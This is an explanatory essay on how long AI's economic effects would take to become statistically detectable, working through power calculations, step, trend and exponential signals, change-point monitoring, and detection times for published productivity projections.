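# When the effects of AI become statistically detectable in economic, capability and safety data

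## What it means for an effect of AI to be detectable

In *We'd Better Watch Out* (1987), a review of a book on American manufacturing, the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere "but in the productivity statistics". Productivity is the amount an economy produces from a given amount of work or other inputs, and a technology that spreads through offices and factories ought to raise it. The book argued that programmable automation had revolutionised manufacturing, but that this claim did not require evidence of a break in productivity growth. Solow called that a cop-out. He pointed out that productivity growth had slowed everywhere, including in Japan, during what everyone felt to be a technological revolution. In 2000, according to a newspaper interview quoted by a reader on the Stand-Up Economist website, he said that computers now did show up in the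 productivity statistics.

Generative AI, the software behind chatbots and coding assistants, has revived the remark. In February 2026, a little over three years after the launch of ChatGPT, Fortune (2026) quoted Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, as saying that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". That could be true because AI has done little so far, or because its effects are real but still too small or too recent to stand out in the data. To tell which, we need to know roughly how long an effect of a given size can go undetected in a given dataset.

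### Three claims that often run together

One claim about the effects of AI is that they exist, meaning that AI has changed what some people produce, earn or do. A second is that a data series has detectably changed, meaning that it has moved away from its expected path by more than chance would plausibly produce. A third is that AI caused that change.

Workers can report effects of AI that are not detectable in earnings or hours, the data one would check first. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations where chatbots are most useful, including software developers, accountants and office clerks, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Many reported real changes, and where employers promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of users said they had taken on entirely new tasks because of them. But when the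 study compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after the tools arrived, it found no difference in earnings or recorded hours, and could exclude average effects larger than 2 percent.

The same records also contain a detectable change without a demonstrated link to AI. Employment of young workers fell in Danish occupations with high AI exposure (a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is used for), as it had in the United States. Humlum and Vestergaard split the figures by whether firms had adopted chatbots and found that the adopters were not driving the fall. This rules out the simplest explanation, that firms employed fewer young workers because they had started using chatbots. AI could still have contributed, since a firm might hold back on hiring because it expects AI to do the work later, or because a rival that uses AI has taken its customers.

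Climate scientists faced this problem earlier and distinguish detection from attribution. The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines detection as showing that something has changed "in some defined statistical sense", without giving a reason for the change. A change counts as detected if it would be unlikely to occur by chance alone, for example with a probability below 10 percent. Attribution means weighing the possible causes, and under the IPCC's definition it requires detection first.

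### A small series with numbers

Suppose an industry's labour productivity, its output per hour worked, would grow by 1.5 percent a year without AI, and that AI adds half a percentage point to that growth every year. The growth without AI is the baseline, and the added half point is the signal. Nobody can observe the baseline once AI has arrived, so analysts have to estimate it, perhaps from the industry's past or from similar industries that use less AI. Everything else that moves the series is noise, including sampling error in surveys, measurement error, the business cycle and strikes. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points, growth will be within 0.9 points of 2 percent, the sum of baseline and signal, in about two years out of three.

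| Year | Baseline (%) | Signal (points) | Noise (points) | Observed growth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +0.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +0.9 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

An analyst sees only the last column and an estimate of the baseline. By luck, the noise cancels out over the four years, so the average is exactly right, at half a point above the baseline. That difference is still too small to count as a detection. If the noise in each year is independent of the others, averaging four years halves its typical size, to 0.45 points. Noise alone would then push the average more than 0.88 points above or below the baseline 5 percent of the time. An analyst who uses 0.88 points as the threshold for detection therefore accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, which means declaring a detection when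 nothing has changed.

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Here, the power to detect a signal of half a point is only 20 percent, so the test would miss a real effect of that size in four out of five repetitions of these four years. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect the test would detect with a stated power, usually 80 percent. Here it is 1.26 points, about two and a half times the actual signal. Accepting a false alarm rate of 10 percent lowers the threshold for detection to 0.74 points, but raises the power only to about 30 percent. These figures are all optimistic because they are calculated as if the baseline were known exactly.

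### Where the delay comes from

Strictly, the detection lag is the time from the start of an effect to its detection. We also include the time it takes to separate the possible causes, because a departure of unknown cause is little evidence about AI. Defined this way, the lag has five parts.

An effect has to grow before it can be detected in data that cover everyone, because a large effect on a few people changes the average very little. In the Danish study, the earnings of chatbot users who moved into a new occupation rose 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but there were too few of these users to raise the overall average.

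Observations then have to accumulate, and an annual series adds only one a year. After that, the data have to be published, which can be quick or very slow. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment figures every month. In March 2026, Humlum and Vestergaard had Danish earnings through December 2024 but company accounts only up to 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. They therefore could not test whether AI had raised firms' revenue, however large the rise was.

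Agencies also revise published figures as fuller returns replace early estimates. Economists use the term "data vintage" for a series as it stood on a particular date. In the invented industry, a revision that raised growth by 0.4 points in each of the four years would increase the departure from 0.5 to 0.9 points and turn the null result into a detection, though a later revision could reverse that.

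Separating the causes may take longest. Monthly employment figures show what happened but not why, as the journalist Yank-Jacobs (2026) writes in *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?*, and economists often have to wait for more data to isolate a cause. Some disputes continue even after the data arrive. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes in a report on AI and employment that studies of industrial robots still reach opposite conclusions about jobs, and that economists still argue over how many jobs the United States lost to trade with China.

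The five parts overlap, so they cannot simply be added up. For example, an effect can keep growing while agencies revise the first figures that recorded it, and an analyst with a good comparison group can start investigating the causes early.

### The argument from a null result

A null result is a finding of no statistically significant effect. People often argue from null results that AI has had no large effect, because a large effect would be visible and none is. The logic is valid, so whether the argument works depends on its two premises, both of which need more detail than they usually get.

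A large effect of AI is detectable only if it changes what a test measures. Anthropic's researchers compared unemployment among the US workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among the least exposed, and estimated that they could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point. They should therefore be able to detect a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group doubled from 3 to 6 percent. But if AI raised unemployment among all workers by the same amount, the test would miss it because the difference between the groups wouldn't change.

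The premise is weaker when the affected part of the economy is small. One common explanation for Solow's puzzle, listed in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999), is that computers were not "everywhere" in an economic sense because they made up a relatively small share of output and of the capital stock. Likewise, if AI makes a tenth of all work 10 percent more productive, total productivity rises by 1 percent. Spread over four years, that is a quarter of a point a year, half the size of the effect that could not be detected in the invented series.

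Economic statistics may also leave out some effects of AI. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, argue that conventional statistics show transformations "only with long lags". One reason is that household benefits from free services mostly leave no market transaction to record. They cite about 15.5 million paying ChatGPT subscribers against an estimated 400 million weekly users. Another reason is that the statistics can miss changes in how firms work. Tables of industrial inputs and outputs, had they existed at the time, would have shown more steam engines and more cotton, but not the rise of the factory. This is a fair objection to relying on such statistics, but it does not account for every missing effect. Unrecorded consumer benefits, for example, do not explain why AI has left a particular worker's wages unchanged.

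Whether an effect of AI is detectable depends on which data one examines. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds clear effects on data-centre investment and memory-chip prices, with price effects large enough to raise headline inflation. It finds only small effects on jobs and productivity so far, and concludes that the recent pickup in US productivity growth mostly predates generative AI. Different measures of productivity could also give different impressions. TecnoAndroid's *IA generativa* (2026) reports that US labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, in line with the past decade, while total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, grew just 0.07 percent over the four quarters to early 2026, after adjustment for how intensively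 firms used their capacity.

Another mistake is to read "not statistically significant" as "zero". In *Two Kinds of Nothing*, Tan (2026) proposes asking which effects remain inside a study's confidence interval, the range of values the data fail to reject. He calls a null result bounded if the interval contains no effect big enough to matter, and vacuous if it contains large effects as well as zero. A bounded null is a real finding. The invented series has a 95 percent interval from −0.38 to +1.38 points. For anyone who thinks half a point a year matters, the data exclude a loss of that size but provide almost no evidence against a gain.

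Professional economists also mistake a failure to detect an effect for evidence that there is none. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, rechecked the estimates behind 135 claims of "no effect" in leading economics journals. Depending on the method, 36 to 63 percent of the estimates could not rule out effects above a lenient threshold for "small". Low statistical power is part of the reason. *Testing for Underpowered Literatures* (2024) puts average power in top economics journals at 38 percent for randomised trials and 54 percent for other studies.

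### How far a null should move belief

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts a number on this. A test misses a real effect with probability 1 minus its power. If there is no effect, it returns a null with probability 1 minus the false-alarm rate. So after a null,

new odds of an effect = old odds × (1 − power) / (1 − false-alarm rate).

A null result from a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 20 percent power multiplies the odds that the effect exists by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. Someone who thought the effect was 50 percent likely should now put it at 46 percent. With 90 percent power, the multiplier is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, and the same person should drop to just under 10 percent. About thirteen independent null results at 20 percent power would move the odds as far as one at 90 percent power, and two studies that use the same survey are not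 independent.

The same test can produce both multipliers. With the four years of invented data, the test has 20 percent power to detect an effect of half a point and 90 percent power to detect one of 1.46 points. A null result is therefore strong evidence against the larger effect but very weak evidence against the smaller one.

Abadie (2018), in *On Statistical Non-Significance*, shows that with plenty of data, null results can be more informative than significant ones. When hardly anyone believes that an effect is exactly zero, a large study that rejects zero confirms what readers already thought, while a null from the same study is a surprise and should move their estimates sharply towards zero. This seems to apply to AI, since few economists would expect its effect to be exactly zero. Rejecting zero would by itself tell them little about how much AI matters, while a precise null would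 surprise them.

Even a precise null result applies only to the period the data cover. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, writing about an earlier wave of AI, argue that optimism about a technology's future is consistent with disappointment in its record so far, and they expect to see both while an economy reorganises around it. That may well be right, but it can turn into the cop-out Solow complained about if nobody has to specify where the promised effect should appear.

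"Detectable" has a definite meaning only for a given data series, effect size, and rates of false alarms and misses. In the invented industry, with 80 percent power and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, four years of annual growth figures are enough to detect a gain of 1.26 points a year but not half a point. Changing the series can change the answer entirely. Mukherjee's *The AI productivity boom has begun* describes a study that looked for AI's effects in stock returns instead of output. The study estimated that between November 2022 and December 2025 AI raised the market's valuation of software-engineering productivity by the equivalent of a permanent 32.6 percent increase. This estimate measures what investors expect, so it could be right even if the output figures for the same years show no detectable effect.

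## How long a change must last to stand out from noise

Four years of data were too few to detect a gain of half a percentage point a year in the invented industry. The same arithmetic also shows how many years would be enough. The easiest case is a step, in which growth rises by a fixed amount on some date and stays at the new rate.

### The wait for a step in growth

If each period's noise is independent and has a standard deviation of σ, averaging n periods reduces that to σ/√n, which statisticians call the standard error. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate declares a detection when the average lies more than 1.96 standard errors from the baseline. It would catch a step of exactly that size only half the time, because noise is as likely to pull the average below the threshold as to push it above. For 80 percent power the step has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, since a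 normally distributed quantity falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 20 percent of the time. If δ is the size of the step, then

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ / √n

and therefore

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)².

In this formula, n is the number of periods after the step, and σ and δ must be in the same units. For the invented industry, with σ at 0.9 points and δ at 0.5, n is a little over 25 years. Because n depends on the square of σ/δ, halving the step or doubling the noise makes detection take four times as long.

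Real productivity figures are much noisier than the invented ones. Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, put the standard deviation of annualized quarterly US productivity growth between 1947 and 2006 at nearly 4 percentage points. The mean was 2.3 percent, and in 43 percent of quarters growth was above 5 percent or below zero. With a standard deviation of 4 points, a 1-point rise in annual growth takes 125 quarters, or about 31 years, to detect. A half-point rise takes about 125 years, and a 3-point rise takes about three and a half years.

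Those estimates may overstate the wait in today's economy, because growth became steadier in the 1980s. Van Norden (*Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, 2010) found that the standard deviation of quarterly growth in Canadian output per worker fell from 3.6 to 1.7 points. For the United States, Hansen (*Structural Breaks*, lecture slides, 2012) estimates that the variance of the unexplained part of GDP growth fell by two-thirds after 1983. If the variance of productivity noise fell by the same proportion, Kahn and Rich's 4 points would be an average of about 4.6 before 1983 and 2.7 afterwards. The 2.7 figure is only a rough guess at current US noise, and it leaves out the financial crisis and the pandemic because Kahn and Rich's data end before them.

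| Gain in annual growth (points) | US, 1947–2006 (σ = 4) | US after 1983, rough guess (σ = 2.7) | Canada after the mid-1980s (σ = 1.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 125 years | 57 years | 23 years |
| 1 | 31 years | 14 years | 5.7 years |
| 2 | 7.8 years | 3.6 years | 1.4 years |
| 3 | 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 0.6 years |

The choice of σ changes the detection time by a factor of more than five. Even with the smallest σ, an effect of half a point a year would take more than two decades to detect.

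### How far to trust these figures

Van Norden's simulations are a useful check on the formula. He generated thousands of artificial series that resembled the Canadian data, added a step to each, and counted how often a statistical test found it. A step of 1.4 points, which doubled the growth rate, had an even chance of detection after about six quarters and a 90 percent chance after five years. A step of 0.7 points took about five years to reach roughly even odds. For even odds, the 0.84 drops out of the formula, which then gives 5.7 quarters for the larger step and 5.7 years for the smaller. The formula and the simulations agree well, but van Norden gave the test the correct date of the step, an advantage no real analyst has.

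The formula treats each quarter's noise as independent, which isn't quite true because some errors reverse the next quarter. If a statistical agency overstates output in one quarter and gets the next one right, measured growth is first too high and then too low, and the two errors cancel in the average. If all the noise in US productivity growth were of this kind, a gain of 1 point a year would take a little under three years to detect instead of 31.

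Business cycles can keep productivity growth above or below the baseline for several quarters in a row. Kahn and Rich note that growth typically falls in a recession and jumps at the start of a recovery. An analyst who starts counting at the bottom of a recession will therefore see what looks like a lasting increase.

Canadian data suggest that persistence slightly outweighs reversal over four years. In van Norden's sample of growth figures as first published, the standard deviation was about 2 points for a single quarter and about 0.6 for the average over sixteen quarters. Independent noise would have given 0.5 for that average, and noise that fully reversed would have given about 0.13. The wait would therefore be some 40 to 50 percent longer than the formula implies. Part of that excess may come from real changes in the trend, which the same calculation counts as noise.

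The estimated baseline is a bigger problem. Suppose an analyst estimates it from m periods of earlier data. The standard error of the gap between the two averages is σ × √(1/n + 1/m), and the wait becomes

n = n₀ × m / (m − n₀),

where n₀ is the wait with a known baseline. With Canadian noise and a gain of 1 point, n₀ is 5.7 years. With twenty years of history to estimate the baseline, the wait rises to about 8 years, and with ten years of history to about 13. If the history is no longer than n₀ itself, the gain never reaches 80 percent power however long the analyst waits, because the error in the baseline does not shrink as new data arrive.

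A longer history would help if the trend had stayed the same, but Kahn and Rich report that US productivity growth averaged close to 3 percent until 1973, 1.5 percent until 1995 and about 3 percent after that. One study that van Norden reviews allows the trend to change over time. Its 90 percent interval for US trend growth at the end of the sample is 1.6 percentage points wide, about three times the size of a hypothetical half-point AI effect.

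### Slow trends and the time of emergence

Few effects arrive as a step. Environmental scientists have long worked with signals that build up gradually, and they have a formula for the wait. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, treat a monthly series, such as the thickness of the ozone layer, as a constant plus a straight-line trend plus noise. They estimate the number of years of data needed to detect the trend as

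n* = [ (3.3 × σ / |ω|) × √((1 + φ) / (1 − φ)) ]^(2/3).

In this formula, ω is the trend per year, σ is the standard deviation of the monthly noise, and φ is the autocorrelation, which is the correlation between one month's noise and the next month's. The factor 3.3 has the same role as 2.8 in the step formula, but is set for 90 percent power.

If the trend is 5 percent a decade and the monthly noise is 10 percent, detection takes 16.3 years with no autocorrelation. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, it takes 23.4 years, because noise that persists from month to month can look like a trend. For a trend of 1 percent a decade, the figures rise to 47.8 and 68.7 years.

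Those figures are less precise than they look, because φ is itself hard to estimate. For an ozone record from Tateno in Japan, the formula gives 13.6 years. If only two years of data had been available to estimate φ, the 95 percent interval would have run from 9 to 20 years. Sudden jumps in a series also delay detection. Weatherhead and colleagues find that a new instrument or a volcanic eruption can lengthen the wait by half or more. A change in how an agency measures output could have the same effect on an economic series.

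The wait to detect a trend grows with the two-thirds power of the noise, so it is much less sensitive to noise than the wait to detect a step. Doubling the noise multiplies the wait by about 1.6 for a trend and by four for a step. Each new year adds an observation and also makes the trend's signal larger, so over n years the standard error of a trend shrinks with n to the power of 3/2, while that of an average shrinks only with the square root of n.

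A step in productivity growth is also a trend in the level of productivity. Analysing the level gives the shorter wait only if noise in the level dies away, as Weatherhead and colleagues require by keeping φ below 1. If a bad quarter lowers the level permanently, noise accumulates in the level alongside the signal and the squared formula applies again.

In *Time of emergence of climate signals*, Hawkins and Sutton (2012) define the time of emergence as the first year in which the ratio of signal to noise exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 1 or 2. The signal is the smooth warming in a climate model, and the noise is the standard deviation of year-to-year temperature variations. They argue that this ratio matters in practice because crops and cities are adapted to the usual range of weather, and serious harm is most likely outside that range.

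A test can therefore detect a trend before it emerges, while it is still small compared with ordinary fluctuations. Li, Thompson and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Lead Time Required for a Linear Trend to Emerge*, point out that a fixed ratio of signal to noise does not correspond to any particular level of statistical significance. For annual data without autocorrelation, they approximate the years needed as 3.6 × (σ/b)^(2/3), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and b is the trend per year. After that long, a trend of the expected size would just reach significance at the 5 percent level, so the test has only about a 50 percent chance of detecting it. In their climate model, London winters warm by about 0.02 degrees a year against noise of 0.6 degrees, and their full calculation gives 41 years. The warming would take 60 years to reach twice the noise.

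Hawkins and Sutton's estimates also show how uncertain such dates are. Across the 15 climate models they compared, the time of emergence for the same region varied by at least 30 years, and in some regions by as much as 60. The models differed in the size of the warming and also, in some places by a factor of three, in the size of the natural fluctuations. A forecast of when AI's effects will become detectable likewise needs estimates of both the effect and the normal fluctuations in the data, and the second is easy to take for granted.

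### How the shape of the signal changes the wait

A third possible shape is exponential growth, in which the signal doubles at regular intervals. We can compare it with the other two using the same invented industry, with annual noise (σ) of 0.9 points and a known baseline. The most powerful test weights each year in proportion to its expected signal. It reaches 80 percent power once the squares of the yearly signals add up to (2.8 × σ)². For a step, this condition reduces to the original formula.

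| Signal in annual growth | Wait with noise of 0.9 points | Wait with noise of 1.8 points | Signal when the first wait ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step of 0.5 points | 26 years | 102 years | 0.5 points |
| Ramp, rising by 0.1 points every year | 12 years | 20 years | 1.2 points |
| Exponential, 0.1 points at first and doubling every two years | 10 years | 12 years | 2.3 points |

Doubling the noise delays detection of the step by 76 years, but delays detection of the exponential signal by only two. With twice the noise, the signal has to be twice as large to stand out, and the exponential signal doubles every two years. Halving the initial signal has the same effect as doubling the noise, so even a large error in the estimate of the initial signal makes little difference to the detection date.

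The wait for detection depends heavily on the doubling time. If the signal doubled every four years instead of every two, the wait would be 17 years instead of 10. For anyone who expects AI's effects to grow exponentially, noisy data is therefore less of a concern than whether the assumed growth rate is right and will last. Exponential growth eventually slows in practice, and a signal that levels off at half a point would resemble the step change.

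The exponential signal can be large by the time it is detected. After the first year in the table, it has added just 0.1 points to growth. By the time the test has a good chance of detecting it, it adds 2.3 points a year, and two years later it would add twice that. If the noise doubles, detection comes only two years later, but the signal doubles in the meantime. The signal also keeps growing while data await publication, so a lag that hardly matters for a step can matter a lot for an exponential signal.

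### Watching the data as they arrive

Each calculation so far has been for a single test on a date chosen in advance. But economists who follow productivity look at every release and want to know as soon as something has changed. Engineers who monitor factory processes face the same problem, and one of their standard tools is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM.

The test keeps a running score. For a suspected step of size δ, each new observation adds

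(δ / σ²) × (x − δ/2)

to the score, where x is observed growth minus the baseline. This is the logarithm of how much more probable the observation would be with the step than without it. If the score would fall below zero, it goes back to zero, so that a long uneventful period cannot build up a deficit that later evidence has to overcome. The test raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

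In the invented industry, growth exceeded the baseline by 1.1 points in the first year, fell 0.6 points short in the second, and then exceeded it by 1.4 and 0.1 points. With δ at 0.5, the score rises to 0.52, falls to zero, rises to 0.71 and then slips to 0.62. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) explains that a threshold of ln γ guarantees that false alarms are at least γ periods apart on average. Limiting false alarms to one a century therefore requires a threshold of 4.6. After four years, the score is about an eighth of that.

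The expected delay follows from the average gain in the score. After a step, the score rises by δ²/2σ² per period on average, so it takes roughly

2σ² × ln(γ) / δ²

periods to reach ln γ. The general form of this result, in *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023), divides ln γ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence an average observation provides that the change has happened. For a step in normally distributed data, the divergence is δ²/2σ².

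No other method can do much better than CUSUM. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) notes that CUSUM achieves the best possible trade-off between the time to a false alarm and the worst-case delay in detection. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that rarer false alarms require more evidence before an alarm, and evidence arrives only as fast as the data supply it. The paper studies how to detect when a language model starts to make things up, and estimates that each token (a word or piece of a word) supplies about 3.5 units of evidence. With Kahn and Rich's noise, one quarter's US productivity data supplies about 0.03 units for a 1-point gain, roughly a hundredth as much, and a better algorithm cannot make up the difference.

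The estimated delay is proportional to ln γ, so allowing one false alarm every thousand years instead of one every hundred makes it only 1.5 times as long. But the delay formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare, and it can greatly overestimate the delay for weak signals. For the invented industry, it gives a delay of 30 years with a threshold of 4.6. A more accurate textbook approximation shows that this threshold would produce a false alarm only about once in 1,200 years. A threshold of about 2.3 is enough to limit false alarms to one a century, and it cuts the average delay to about 13 years. For a 1-point gain in US productivity growth, with σ at 4 and one false alarm a century, the simple formula gives a delay of 48 years and the more accurate one gives about 15.

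The monitoring rule's 15 years is an average delay, whereas the single test's 31 years is the wait for an 80 percent chance of detection, so the two figures can't be compared directly. The monitoring rule is also more likely to give a false alarm. Over 31 years, a rule that averages one false alarm a century has about a 27 percent chance of giving at least one, compared with 5 percent for the single test.

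### The cost of many looks, dates and series

CUSUM limits false alarms because its threshold accounts for repeated checking. Most commentary on economic data makes no such adjustment. Suppose nothing has changed, but an analyst reruns an ordinary 5 percent significance test each year on all the data so far. The probability of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent after five tests and about 19 percent after ten, and it approaches 100 percent if the testing continues indefinitely.

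Detecting a change takes stronger evidence when the analyst has to search for its date. If the analyst picks a date before seeing the data, an ordinary test can compare growth before and after it. If the analyst tries every date and reports the most striking, even pure noise will usually produce an apparent change. The econometrician Donald Andrews worked out how large the biggest gap must be to count as significant when the date is unknown. For a change in a single quantity such as average growth, Hansen's slides give a 1 percent threshold of 12.16 for the test statistic, compared with 6.63 for a date fixed in advance. This raises the required gap from 2.6 to 3.5 standard errors, and keeping an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change of the same size then takes roughly 60 percent more data.

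A strong result can remain significant after this penalty. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, applied such a test to US productivity in durable manufacturing and found a break, with a p-value of 0.16 percent. Van Norden suspected that the test was too lenient because it had searched unusually close to the end of the data. He simulated series without any break, and the corrected p-value was 0.97 percent, which is still strong evidence. A weaker result in Hansen's slides did not remain significant, as the p-value for a test of a US GDP forecasting model was 0.8 percent by the standard tables but 10.6 percent by simulation.

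These break tests are unreliable near the end of a series, where few observations follow the candidate date, so researchers usually exclude the first and last 15 percent of the sample. For US productivity data from 1947 to mid-2026, that rules out every date after about the middle of 2014. A break at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT came out, would become eligible only around 2036. Starting the sample later would make that break eligible sooner, but there would still be few observations after it. In van Norden's simulations with ten years of monthly data, a test with a nominal 5 percent false-alarm rate gave false alarms about 9 percent of the time, even with a fifth of the sample excluded at each end.

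Andrews later designed a test for recent breaks, which checks whether the latest observations fit the old pattern worse than earlier stretches of the same length did. Van Norden ran it on Canadian productivity data as they stood in each quarter from 1990 to 2009. Most of the apparent breaks appeared during recessions, and many disappeared within about a year. Evidence for a break in early 1999 lasted until GDP was revised in May 2002. After he adjusted for having searched over many dates, significant evidence remained in only two periods, the start of 2001 and the end of 2008.

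Other series may contain several breaks. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews a method by Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron that chooses the set of break dates with the smallest sum of squared errors. Extra breaks always improve the fit, even in pure noise, so here too the thresholds have to allow for the search. Casini and Perron note that the usual confidence intervals for the dates are too narrow when breaks are small, while a more reliable method can give intervals as long as the whole sample. In Hansen's GDP example, the 90 percent interval is three years wide by the usual method and thirty by the more reliable one. A thirty-year interval would be little help in linking a break to the arrival of a particular technology.

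Finally, testing more series raises the chance of a false alarm. Testing 20 industries at the 5 percent level produces one false alarm on average, and if the industries are independent, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. The simplest remedy is to test each industry at the 0.25 percent level. This raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 3 standard errors and nearly doubles how long a change in each industry must last to be detected.

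Combining data series can shorten the wait. If AI raised growth by the same amount in all 20 industries and their noise were independent, the average across industries would have a twentieth of the variance, and the wait would be a twentieth as long. In practice the gain is smaller, because recessions hit most industries together. Researchers can also combine different measures of one economy, as Kahn and Rich do with productivity, pay and consumption.

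## How AI's effects build up and which series show them first

The waiting times calculated so far are for effects of an assumed size. The actual size depends on how many people use AI, how much of their work they use it for, and how much more productive it makes them at that part. As a rough approximation,

gain in productivity = adoption × share of work affected × gain per task.

All three factors are usually well below one, so the product is much smaller than any of them.

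### An example with current adoption figures

Estimates of adoption differ widely, mostly because surveys count different things. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, compare two surveys of firms. The US Census Bureau found that about 17 percent of firms used AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey had reported 88 percent in November 2025. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of 200,000 firms, only a handful of them large corporations, while large corporations made up much of McKinsey's sample. Gallup found that half of US workers had used AI at work by late 2025, but only 13 percent used it daily.

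Esposito and Zhang (2026) report in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* that 24 percent of US firms with employees used AI by October 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, 45 percent of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs, up from 33 percent in mid-2024. Changes in survey wording can also look like changes in adoption. The Census figure jumped from 10 to 17 percent between October and November 2025, when the Bureau started asking about AI in any business function instead of only in producing goods or services.

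For the other two factors, we can use the economist Daron Acemoglu's assumptions, as listed in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025). Acemoglu assumes that 20 percent of US work tasks are exposed to AI and that AI saves 27 percent of labour costs on the tasks it takes over. With 45 percent adoption, the gain is 0.45 × 0.20 × 0.27, or 2.4 percent. That is almost certainly too high, because it assumes that all users apply AI to every exposed task and turn all the time they save into extra output. If only the 13 percent who use AI daily count as adopters, the gain is 0.7 percent.

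These are gains in the level of productivity, whereas its growth depends on how fast adoption rises. Between mid-2024 and mid-2026, adoption among workers rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Under the same assumptions about tasks, this adds 0.32 percentage points to annual productivity growth. If current US noise is 2.7 points, which is a rough guess, an increase of that size would take about 140 years to detect.

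The contribution also ends when adoption levels off, unless people start to use AI for more of their work or gain more from each use. Data on both are scarce. Coyle and Poquiz point out that surveys typically record whether a firm uses AI but not how much it spends or on which services. Using an adoption rate of 45 percent instead of 13 percent multiplies the estimated gain by about 3.5. The time needed to detect a step change is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so the higher rate shortens detection time by a factor of about twelve.

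### Projected gains and their detection times

Acemoglu's projection uses nearly the same formula. He assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of the exposed tasks within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Saving 27 percent of the labour cost on those tasks saves 1.2 percent of all labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so total factor productivity rises by about 0.7 percent. The April 2024 version of the paper, which Cunningham cites, puts the upper limit at 0.71 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. A later version lowered it to 0.66 percent. The final published version is Acemoglu (2025), *The simple macroeconomics of AI*.

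In March 2023, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise US labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, about twenty times the figure above. The ten years start only after widespread adoption, a condition that headlines often omit. They say productivity booms in earlier technological revolutions began when about half of businesses had adopted the technology. With 24 percent of US firms using AI, the ten years may not have started.

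In July 2026, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, gave a forecast between these two. According to 冯's article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (2026), Furman expects US labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5 percent to about 2.5 percent a year. He contrasted this with the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

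Cunningham's list also includes a 2025 projection by Alex Arnon of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, who expects AI to add 1.5 percent to US productivity by 2035, or about 0.15 points a year. The step formula gives these detection times, if the baseline is known exactly:

| Projection | Gain in annual growth (points) | US noise, 1947–2006 (σ = 4) | US noise after 1983, rough guess (σ = 2.7) | Canadian noise after the mid-1980s (σ = 1.7) |
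|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 6,400 years | 2,900 years | 1,160 years |
| Arnon | 0.15 | 1,400 years | 640 years | 250 years |
| Furman | 1.0 | 31 years | 14 years | 5.7 years |
| Hatzius and colleagues | 1.5 | 14 years | 6.4 years | 2.5 years |

Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity, and the gain in labour productivity might be 50 percent larger. Even then, detecting it would take about 1,300 years with the middle estimate of noise. That wait is hypothetical, because his projection covers only ten years of extra growth. Ten years of data with that noise give 80 percent power to detect a step of 1.2 points or more. If Acemoglu is right, the effect will never be detectable in the aggregate series. Furman's gain of 1 point would have about a 65 percent chance of detection within ten years.

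The time needed to detect the effect in Furman's forecast also depends heavily on the baseline. He calculates that US labour productivity growth has already averaged 2.1 percent since the end of 2019, and he attributes only about half a point of the total growth since then to AI. Growth of 2.5 percent is 1 point above a 1.5 percent baseline, which would take about 14 years to detect, but only 0.4 points above the recent 2.1 percent, which would take about 89.

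At the other extreme, growth is 18 percent a year in a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh if AI automates all work within 20 years, and 30 percent in one by the research group Epoch. Acceleration on that scale would stand out in the first quarter or two of data. The current figures show that such growth has not begun, but they provide very little evidence about which of the more modest projections is right.

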